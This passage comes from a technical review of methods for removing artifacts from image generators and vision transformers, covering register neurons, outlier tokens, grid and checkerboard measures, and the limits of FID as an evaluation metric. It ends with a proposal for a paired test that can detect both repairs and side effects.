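where aₙ(p) is the neuron's activation at position p. The score is therefore the neuron's average activation at outlier positions. For OpenCLIP, they select the ten highest-scoring neurons and call them *register neurons*.

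The edit leaves the weights unchanged and adds one token, initially all zeros, to the model's input. As the model runs, the edit copies each register neuron's highest activation to the added token and sets that neuron's activation at every other token to zero. For example, if a register neuron has activations of 0.2, 9, 0.1 and 7 at four patches, its activation becomes 9 at the added token and 0 at all four patches.

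The large activations then appear in the added token, and the patches no longer contain outliers. The same procedure can move an outlier to any chosen patch, while intervening on random neurons has little effect. This is good evidence that the selected neurons cause the outliers rather than just respond to them.

The edit moves the activations rather than deleting them because the model depends on them. OpenCLIP classified 71.3% of test photographs correctly both before and after the edit. An ordinary ablation, which set the register neurons to zero everywhere without the added token, reduced performance by about 20%.

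The benefits depend on the model and the task. In DINOv2, another recognition model, the edit raised the share of correctly located objects on one dataset from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% that a version trained with registers reached. OpenCLIP's score on the same test barely changed, from 30.8% to 30.9%.

A patch evidently loses its original information when it becomes an outlier. OpenAI's CLIP can misidentify an object that has the wrong word written on it. When Jiang and colleagues moved the outliers onto the patches that contained the word, the rate of such mistakes fell from 50.5% to 7.5%. A similar loss in an image generator could damage local detail, but none of these tests involves generated images.

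### Registers in image generation

*Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* applies registers to a generator with a *representation autoencoder*, which uses a recognition model as its encoder. A diffusion transformer learns to generate the encoder's features, and a decoder turns them into pixels. The encoder in the main experiments, SigLIP2-B, has severe outliers in its last few layers, and the diffusion transformer develops its own in its intermediate layers.

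The researchers added a test-time register to the encoder, using the method just described, and 36 trained registers to the generator. To test whether the outliers harm training only because they produce extreme errors, they also excluded tokens with a norm above 100, about 0.1% of all tokens, from the generator's training loss.

The table also reports the *Inception Score*, which is higher when a classifier recognises each generated image confidently and the images cover many categories. As before, precision measures realism and recall measures variety.

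| Change | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.89 | 156.54 | 0.686 | 0.562 |
| Outliers left out of the training loss | 6.06 | 152.72 | 0.686 | 0.562 |
| Test-time register in the encoder | 4.63 | 177.20 | 0.748 | 0.542 |
| Trained registers in the generator | 5.33 | 166.20 | 0.702 | 0.556 |
| Both kinds of register | 4.58 | 165.99 | 0.725 | 0.560 |

Most of the improvement comes from editing the encoder. Adding registers to the generator too lowers FID by only 0.05 more, while Inception Score and precision get worse and recall improves. Changing the number of registers can affect FID by more than that. Without the encoder edit, FID was 6.16 with one register in the generator, which is worse than with none, and 5.58 with 100. The 0.05 gain is therefore weak evidence that the two kinds of register work better together.

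For every row, the researchers kept the encoder's weights but trained a new generator on the edited encoder's output, so none of these rows describes the repair of a finished generator. The encoder supplies the features that the generator learns to imitate, but it plays no part in turning noise into a new picture. Editing the encoder after the generator has finished training would therefore not change the generator's pictures.

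In the main tests, the researchers left only the decoder unchanged. It had learned to decode features from the unedited encoder, but it also worked with a generator trained on edited features. Retraining the decoder for the edited features gave FIDs between 5.28 and 6.00, worse than the 4.58 with the original decoder. This suggests that the edit changes the features only mildly.

The training-loss experiment masked high-norm tokens only when computing the generator's training error, so it didn't test what happens when someone removes or moves outliers inside a trained generator. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey of tokens that attract a disproportionate share of attention, cites the result as showing that merely masking high-norm tokens is ineffective, which is broader than what the experiment tested.

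The encoder edit also needed adjusting for SigLIP2-So400, a larger encoder with two separate groups of outliers. One pass removed only the more prominent group and lowered FID from 7.04 to 6.66. Searching again for the remaining neurons and moving both groups together lowered it to 6.48. Stopping after the first successful edit may therefore miss another source of the same defect.

### Whether generators have outlier tokens at all

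Another study disagrees about the generator itself. Starodubcev, Sudakov and colleagues (2026), in *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, found no noticeable outliers among the patch tokens of the diffusion transformers they trained, but registers still improved some of them. These are the FIDs for their smaller models:

| What the generator produces | Without registers | With registers |
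|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 7.39 | 5.30 |
| Latents of a conventional autoencoder | 10.40 | 9.40 |
| Features of a recognition model | 6.58 | 7.48 |

The last row also conflicts with the earlier results, in which registers improved generators of this kind. The two studies used different networks and training settings, and their main experiments used different encoders, so it's unclear which difference explains the conflict.

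Starodubcev and colleagues suggest that patch tokens in a generator don't become outliers, because each one has to help predict its own part of the image. Registers have no such task, and some of them did develop large norms, while others held information about the content of the image. Adding registers also made the intermediate features smoother in the early, noisy steps of generation. On this account, registers help by giving the network extra working space rather than by removing an existing defect.

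The studies may disagree partly because the researchers looked at different layers. Starodubcev and colleagues found occasional outliers in large text-to-image models, but these disappeared in later layers, which is compatible with outliers in the intermediate layers. In both studies, though, the generators learned to use their registers during training. Neither study tests whether moving activations into an untrained token would improve a generator that has already been trained.

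### Large activations that pictures need

Unusually large activations aren't necessarily defects. *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) describes an ablation in trained image generators, including Stable Diffusion 3. In these models, a few of the numbers in each token are far larger than the rest, and they occur at the same positions in every token, such as position 293 in Stable Diffusion 3. An outlier token, by contrast, is large compared with other tokens.

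Setting these few activations to zero visibly degraded fine detail, while zeroing the same number of randomly chosen ones had almost no effect. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) also reports such activations in Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, and finds that disrupting them harms local detail but hardly changes what the picture shows.

The random control has the same weakness as in *GAN Dissection*, because zeroing a small activation changes less than zeroing a large one. Even so, the loss of detail shows that an editor can't identify faulty activations by size alone. These experiments tested fine detail in general and did not measure a patch grid.

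### Registers and grid-like features

*Resolving Representation Ambiguity in Feedforward Novel View Synthesis Transformer via Semantic-Spatial Decoupling* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether registers reduce a grid, although the grid is in the network's internal features. The network is a transformer that takes a few photographs of a scene and renders it from a new camera position. Each input token combines the colours of a patch with numbers that describe the camera's line of sight through each pixel. The features in the middle layers had a grid-like pattern.

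To measure it, the researchers defined a *grid artifact score* in decibels:

GAS = 10 log₁₀(E_axis / E_diag).

E_axis is the power of medium and fine patterns that run horizontally or vertically, and E_diag is the power of diagonal patterns at similar frequencies. A score of 10 dB means that the horizontal and vertical patterns have ten times as much power as the diagonal ones. On artificial backgrounds, the score rose steadily as the researchers made the added grid stronger, and it changed by less than 0.12 dB when they added random noise.

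In layer 8 of the 12-layer model, the score was 13.11 dB without registers and 13.85 dB with them, or ratios of about 20 and 24. In layer 12, registers raised the score from 5.56 to 5.67 dB. They also made the rendered pictures slightly less accurate, with PSNR falling from 26.10 to 26.04 dB. Registers therefore didn't help here, even though the model was trained with them.

The cause appears to be the camera information. In a network that processes colour and camera information in separate branches, the layer-8 score was 5.06 dB in the colour branch and 19.18 dB in the camera branch, and PSNR rose to 26.70 dB. The grid remained in this network even with every input pixel set to zero, so it can't have come from the photographs. However, this remedy requires a new architecture and new training, and a text-to-image generator normally has no camera information to separate.

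Wu and colleagues also tested whether the grid harms the pictures by adding to it, rather than removing it, in layer 8 of the original model. As a control, they added a diagonal pattern from the same frequency range, which changed the features slightly more than the added grid did.

| Strength of added pattern | Change in grid score | PSNR loss, grid | PSNR loss, diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | +0.24 dB | 0.002 dB | 0.003 dB |
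| 0.05 | +0.59 dB | 0.031 dB | 0.022 dB |
| 0.10 | +1.15 dB | 0.140 dB | 0.095 dB |
| 0.20 | +2.19 dB | 0.507 dB | 0.394 dB |

From a strength of 0.05 upward, the grid did more damage than the diagonal pattern. But the diagonal pattern did more than half as much damage as the grid, so much of the loss probably comes from disturbing the features in any way. The experiment also doesn't show that weakening the existing grid would improve the pictures, since the later layers learned to work with it.

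The other evidence that the grid matters is a correlation across five versions of the model. Versions with a higher score in the last layer tended to have a lower PSNR, with a rank correlation of −0.70. With only five versions, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur by chance about 23% of the time. The researchers say the correlation doesn't establish a cause.

The score could also be misleading in other settings. It doesn't measure whether a pattern repeats at the patch size, so the edges of walls and windows could raise it too. A checkerboard that alternates in both directions at once, like a chessboard, would lower the score because its power is on the diagonal.

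### Locating a defect in time

Edits to registers and decoders require someone to identify a component first. *Temporal Score Analysis for Understanding and Correcting Diffusion Artifacts* instead looks for when and where in the image a defect begins. The paper divides generation into three phases: the model establishes a general layout, tries out local variations, and then works these into consistent detail. The abrupt updates that signal a defect mostly occur in the middle phase.

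At each step t, the model estimates a *score* s for every pixel, which indicates how the pixel should change to make the image more probable. The method marks a pixel at position (i, j) if

|Δ(w(t) · s(i, j, t))| > τ,

where Δ is the change from one step to the next. The weight w(t) compensates for the fact that scores shrink during generation. The threshold τ is the larger of two values, the typical spread of these changes and the average of the stored scores. Marked areas accumulate over the steps the method monitors.

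The method then corrects the marked area once. It adds fresh noise to the model's current guess at the finished picture in that area and randomly perturbs the result, so that the remaining steps redraw that area. This works best when about 48% of the diffusion time remains. Any later, the model has too few steps left to produce consistent detail.

Two simpler corrections did less well than the full method. On faces, returning the marked area to an earlier state worsened FID from 36.69 to 37.09. Directly limiting abrupt changes lowered it to 36.36, almost as good as the full method's 36.28, but on horses its FID was 29.26, compared with 27.66 for the full method.

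The researchers also combined their correction with a detector trained on labelled defects, from *Perceptual Artifacts Localization for Image Synthesis Tasks*. FID was then better on two of the five datasets and worse on the other three. So the unlabelled signal can be competitive with a trained detector, and it is faster, taking 0.09 seconds per image instead of 0.79. But the researchers didn't compare against correcting randomly chosen areas of the same size, so some of the gain could come from redrawing part of the picture at a favourable moment, whether or not that part was defective. The method does mark some areas without defects, because the model sometimes resolves an abrupt change by itself.

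The method edits the sampling procedure, not the network, and the same weights compute every position at every step, so it doesn't show which layer or channel produced the defect. It could still narrow a later search, for instance by showing which steps and positions to target with activation patching.

Redrawing is unlikely to help with a patch grid. The remaining steps use the same network with the same patch borders, so they could reproduce the grid in the same place.

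## Whether the tests could have detected side effects

An edit that removes a checkerboard can also blur hair, change a face or make the generator's pictures more alike. Tests of edits to generators can miss these side effects because most rely on FID, and several compute it only on images chosen for their defects.

### What resizing does to a fine pattern

Before computing FID, the software resizes every image, real or generated, to 299×299 pixels, the size Inception was trained on. Inception then extracts the features used in the formula. Proper resizing blurs a large image before shrinking it, by an amount that depends on how much it will shrink. Without enough blur, detail too fine for the smaller image turns into false patterns, an error called *aliasing*.

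Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, measured how much resizing affects FID. They shrank the same 1024×1024 photographs of faces in several ways and computed the FID between the results, which should ideally be zero. Two methods that blur properly differed by 0.64. The routines in two common FID programs, which do not adjust the blur, differed from the reference method by about 4.3, and dropping pixels gave 7.4. StyleGAN2's score against real faces was 2.98. It rose to 7.45 when only the generated faces went through a faulty routine, but fell to 2.75 when both sets did. Scores from different studies may therefore not be comparable, but comparing scores within one study is safer.

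Parmar and his co-authors did not test checkerboards, but the effect of resizing on them follows from the image sizes. Shrinking an image from 1024 pixels wide to 299 leaves one pixel for every 3.4, so the smaller image cannot represent a pattern that repeats every two or even four pixels. Proper blurring before shrinking removes nearly all of such a pattern, so FID hardly depends on whether the generator produces a checkerboard. Without the blur, a two-pixel pattern becomes a false one that repeats about every 3.5 pixels in the smaller image. FID might respond to this false pattern, even though it does not appear in the full-size image.

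A 256×256 image must be enlarged to fit Inception's input size. The checkerboard pattern survives with a period of about 2.3 pixels, although interpolation makes it fade and return roughly every seven pixels. FID could detect this pattern if Inception's features are sensitive to it.

### Gains that hide losses

Even where FID responds to a defect, it combines realism and variety in one number. For a single feature, the formula reduces to

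FID = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²,

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Suppose the feature has mean 10 and standard deviation 3 in real photographs, and mean 12 and standard deviation 3 in generated ones. FID is 4. An edit moves the mean to 10 but halves the standard deviation to 1.5, and FID falls to 2.25. The score improves although the pictures have lost half their variation in this feature. *CADMA* (2026) makes the general point that a better FID doesn't show whether realism, diversity or both have improved.

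FID also doesn't depend on which picture came from which latent code, so the score could stay the same even if an edit turned every face into a different but equally typical one. The turned head in one of Tousi and colleagues' examples is a side effect of this kind.

Recall measures variety separately. Jeong and colleagues used it to compare groups of unedited images, and the groups with less local activation had higher precision but slightly lower recall than those with more. But they report only the realism score for the corrected images, so their test cannot show whether the correction reduced variety.

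### How many images FID needs

FID is too high on average when it comes from a small sample. Part of the reason is that the average of a few images is only an estimate. With N generated images, the estimated squared distance between the means exceeds the true one by an average of

Tr(Σ) / N,

where Tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of the generated images' features. If the variances add up to 100, the excess is 1 for 100 images and 0.01 for 10,000. The covariance part of the formula adds a bias of its own.

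The excess depends on the generator as well as on N. Chong and Forsyth (2020), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, conclude that one model can score better than another simply because its bias is smaller, even when both use the same number of images. The same problem can arise when comparing a generator before and after an edit, because an edit that makes the images more alike lowers Tr(Σ) and therefore this part of the bias.

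In *M3-Score* (2026), a study of generated radiology images, mean FID fell from 169.5 to 67.3 as the sample grew to 500 images, although the data stayed the same. Across repeated draws of the same size, the standard deviation was 9.0% of the mean for 25 images, 3.6% for 100 and 1.25% for 500. *M3-Score* therefore describes FID as suitable for internal comparisons at a fixed sample size. But a repeatable score can still be biased, and Chong and Forsyth's result means the bias may not cancel when two generators are compared.

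Tousi and colleagues found drops of 4% for StyleGAN2 and 1% for U-Net GAN, using 100 images from each. These drops are about as large as the spread in the radiology study, or smaller. The comparison is rough because the spread may be different for faces, and because the edited faces came from the same latent codes as the originals, which removes some of the variation between draws.

### Invisible changes and visible damage

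Changes that people don't notice can greatly affect FID. Parmar and colleagues saved 256×256 photographs of faces as JPEG files at quality 75, a common default. The compressed photographs looked the same as the originals, but the FID between the two sets was about 21. The FID scores of recent generators of such faces typically differ by less than 1.

Compressing generated images can also improve the score. The church photographs used to train one StyleGAN2 were JPEG files, and when the researchers slightly compressed the generated churches, FID fell from 4.00 to 3.48 with no change to the generator. Tousi and colleagues used churches from the same photo collection. An edit that removes fine detail could improve FID in a similar way, by making generated images more like compressed photographs. Nobody has tested whether this contributed to the published gains.

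Visible damage, however, doesn't always raise FID. Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, criticise the score for representing modern, varied images poorly and for assuming that their features follow a normal distribution. In their experiments, FID scores contradicted human ratings and failed to track the level of distortion. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) cites cases in which stronger distortion gave a better score, and one in which tuning a generator for the lowest FID produced the worst individual images, according to an automatic model of human preference.

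Jayasumana and colleagues propose a replacement, CMMD, which uses features from CLIP and a distance that doesn't assume a normal distribution. CMMD was far more stable in the radiology study, where its mean changed by a factor of only 1.04 across sample sizes. According to *TRIG* (2026), a paper on measuring realistic texture, most studies of these scores' reliability criticise the Inception features rather than the method of comparison. But new features don't solve the resizing problem, because any score that resizes images before analysing them can miss a fine checkerboard.

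### Tests on images chosen for their defects

A test on defective images can show repairs, but it contains no good images for the edit to spoil. Let p be the share of the generator's images that are defective, r the share of those that the edit repairs, and h the share of good images that it spoils. The edit reduces the number of defective images only if

p·r > (1 − p)·h.

Suppose 10% of images are defective, and an edit repairs half of them but spoils 10% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 images, it repairs 50 and spoils 90, so the number of defective images rises from 100 to 140. A test on only the 100 originally defective images would detect the 50 repairs but none of the 90 new defects.

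The rarer the defect, the smaller the share of good images an edit can spoil before the harm outweighs the repairs. For sequential correction, the limit is 11% for churches, but about 32% for bedrooms and 33% for faces, where defects are more common. If a defect appeared in only 1% of images and the edit repaired half of those, spoiling just over 0.5% of the good images would cancel the benefit.

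Bau and colleagues chose test images that strongly activate the edited units. Switching the units off has a large effect on these images, for better or worse, so the test can detect harm in them, but not in images where the units are moderately active and contribute something useful.

A paired test on unselected images measures both repair and harm. The researcher draws latent codes at random, generates each image with and without the edit, and compares the two. Pairing also makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose the strength of a pattern varies between images with a standard deviation of 5, and an edit lowers it by 1 on average, with the individual changes having a standard deviation of 2. The standard error of the difference is about 0.7 with two independent groups of 100 images, nearly as large as the effect, but only 0.2 with 100 pairs.

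Selection matters less when the checkerboard appears in every image, because there are no defect-free images to leave out. Every before-and-after pair can show both whether the pattern is gone and what else changed.

### What a random edit rules out

Switching off randomly chosen units shows whether any edit of the same kind would have improved the score. If a slight loss of detail improves FID, for instance, random ablation might improve it too. In the test by Bau and colleagues it didn't, and viewers showed no preference.

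An even split among viewers doesn't show that random ablation was harmless, because they would also split evenly if it improved half of the images and damaged the other half. A single random set of units is also a weak comparison, since another might have done better. The result would be more convincing if the chosen units beat 19 random sets, because a set no better than random would do that only one time in 20.

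The control should also disturb the network about as much as the edit does. Wu and colleagues, for example, compared an added grid with a diagonal pattern from the same frequency range. In the two-channel example, the correction changed the kernel from (1, 1, 1) to (0.75, 1.5, 0.75). An equivalent control would change it to (1.43, 1, 0.57), which has the same total squared change in the weights but leaves the phase sums at 2 and 1. If the correction removes the checkerboard and the control does not, the change in phase sums is responsible, not the size of the disturbance.

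Even a well-matched control only helps explain an improvement. It can't show how the edit affects images outside the test, or reveal harm that the score does not measure.

### Measuring the checkerboard directly

A checkerboard repeats at a known interval, so it is possible to measure its strength without Inception. For a row of N pixels y[n], the *discrete Fourier transform* gives the strength of a wave that repeats k times across the row:

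X[k] = Σₙ y[n] · e^(−2πikn/N).

Its power is |X[k]|². A layer with stride s creates a pattern that repeats N/s times, so the measure is

R = |X[N/s]|² / average of |X[k]|² at neighbouring values of k.

At stride 2, X[N/2] is the sum of the even-numbered pixels minus the sum of the odd-numbered ones, counting from zero. For the sequence 4, 3, 4, 3, it is 4 − 3 + 4 − 3 = 2, so the power is 4. The corrected output is 3.5 everywhere, so both are zero.

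Four pixels are too few to calculate R, because the power at the neighbouring frequencies is zero. In a longer row that contains an edge, such as 4, 3, 4, 3, 5, 4, 5, 4, the power at N/2 is 16 and the power at the neighbouring frequencies is about 1.17, so R is about 14. After correction, the row is 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5. The edge remains and the neighbouring power is still about 1.17, but R falls to zero.

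A picture needs the same calculation for horizontal, vertical and diagonal alternation. If the stride s is above 2, multiples of N/s also matter, and so do lower frequencies if an earlier layer creates a coarser pattern. The images must keep their original size and should be in a lossless format such as PNG, which Parmar and colleagues recommend for training images. JPEG discards fine detail and compresses in blocks of 8×8 pixels, which can leave a grid with the same 8-pixel spacing as the positions in an eightfold-downsampled latent.

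R alone can't detect blur. Averaging neighbouring pixels removes the two-pixel alternation completely, but it also removes about 98% of the power at 0.45 cycles per pixel, near the maximum frequency of 0.5. A researcher should therefore also report the power at neighbouring frequencies, and compare both values with those of real photographs. The grid artifact score that Wu and colleagues use can't replace R, because it compares directions instead of neighbouring frequencies.

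Real texture can have the same period as a checkerboard artifact. Suppose striped cloth has pixel values 5, 3, 5, 3 in one image and 3, 5, 3, 5 in another, while a checkerboard has values 4, 3, 4, 3 in both. The Fourier coefficient X[N/2] is 4 and −4 for the cloth, and 2 both times for the checkerboard. Squaring before averaging gives 16 for the cloth and 4 for the checkerboard, so the cloth looks like the worse defect. Averaging before squaring gives 0 for the cloth and 4 for the checkerboard, because only the checkerboard is tied to the pixel grid.

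This can fail if the checkerboard reverses between pictures, which can happen when different channels dominate. In that case, it helps to measure R in smooth areas of the picture, such as skies and walls. The researcher should use the same areas before and after the edit.

### The published tests side by side

The table includes two edits that don't target visual defects, because their tests checked for harm more directly.

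| Edit | Target | Images tested | Control | Measure | Harm checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box filter, Sugawara and colleagues | Checkerboard, super-resolution | One photograph | Network trained with filter | PSNR, SSIM | Yes, on that photograph |
| 20 units off, Bau and colleagues | General defects | 10,000 with high activation | Random units | FID, preference | Not on ordinary images |
| Rank-one update, *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* | Watermarks | 1,000 generated | Unit ablation | Watermark count | No figures |
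| Sequential correction, Tousi and colleagues | General defects | 1,000 defective per generator | Random units | FID, ratings | Examples only |
| Curvature-based correction, Jeong and colleagues | General defects | 1,000 with most local activation | No random units | Realism score | Not on ordinary images |
| Rare neurons off, *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?* | General defects | 1,300 defective faces | Random active neurons | FID | Not on ordinary images |
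| Interactive ablation, Zhou and Yamaguchi | Stains, watermarks, patterns | Example pictures | None | By eye | Examples only |
| Test-time register, *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* | Outlier tokens, image recognition | Test photographs | Random neurons | Accuracy | Yes |
| NeMo, Hintersdorf and colleagues | Memorised images | 500 prompts | Random neurons | Similarity, FID | Yes, ordinary prompts |

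The only checkerboard edit in the table was checked against an original photograph. A generated picture has no original photograph, so the researcher has to compare the edited picture with the unedited one and decide which differences are damage.

### A test that would detect harm

In a sufficient test, the researcher finds the units and chooses every setting using one set of latent codes or prompts, then judges the finished edit by running it once on a separate set. For a text-to-image model, the new prompts should include vivid colours and clear skies, where a checkerboard is easiest to see, and cloth, hair and foliage, where an edit could remove real texture. The researcher keeps every resulting image.

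Each latent code or prompt then produces a set of pictures from the same starting noise: the original, the edited version, several versions with random edits of similar size, and the original after a plain blur. A suitable blur applies the filter (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) along rows and columns. Blurring requires no knowledge of the network, so an internal edit is only worth making if it preserves more detail than the blur does.

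For every version, the researcher measures R and the neighbouring power at full size. A good edit brings R close to its value in real photographs and leaves the neighbouring power nearly unchanged. Recall, computed on the same number of images before and after the edit, shows whether variety has fallen. The researcher can also report FID if the sample contains tens of thousands of images and the images from every version go through the same resizing routine.

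People should see the original and edited pictures side by side, in random order and without being told which is which. The display must not shrink the pictures, since that could hide the checkerboard. Viewers should say separately whether the pattern is weaker, whether anything else has changed and which picture they prefer, with "no difference" as an option. Several people need to judge each pair, because raters can disagree. When Tousi and colleagues had corrected bedroom pictures rated, the share judged normal had a standard deviation of 8.6 percentage points between raters, compared with 0.9 for churches.

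The number of pairs limits how much harm the test can rule out. If viewers find no damage in 300 randomly chosen pairs, the true rate of damage could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 pairs.

The last comparison is with a generator of the same design, trained on the same data but with resize-convolution throughout. It shows how good the images can be when the network never learns to depend on the faulty layer. Its images can't be paired with the others, because the same latent code produces a different scene in a separately trained network, so the comparison has to use whole sets of images and several training runs. Training a large model several times takes a lot of compute, but it is feasible for a small GAN, where the phase sums are also easiest to calculate and correct.
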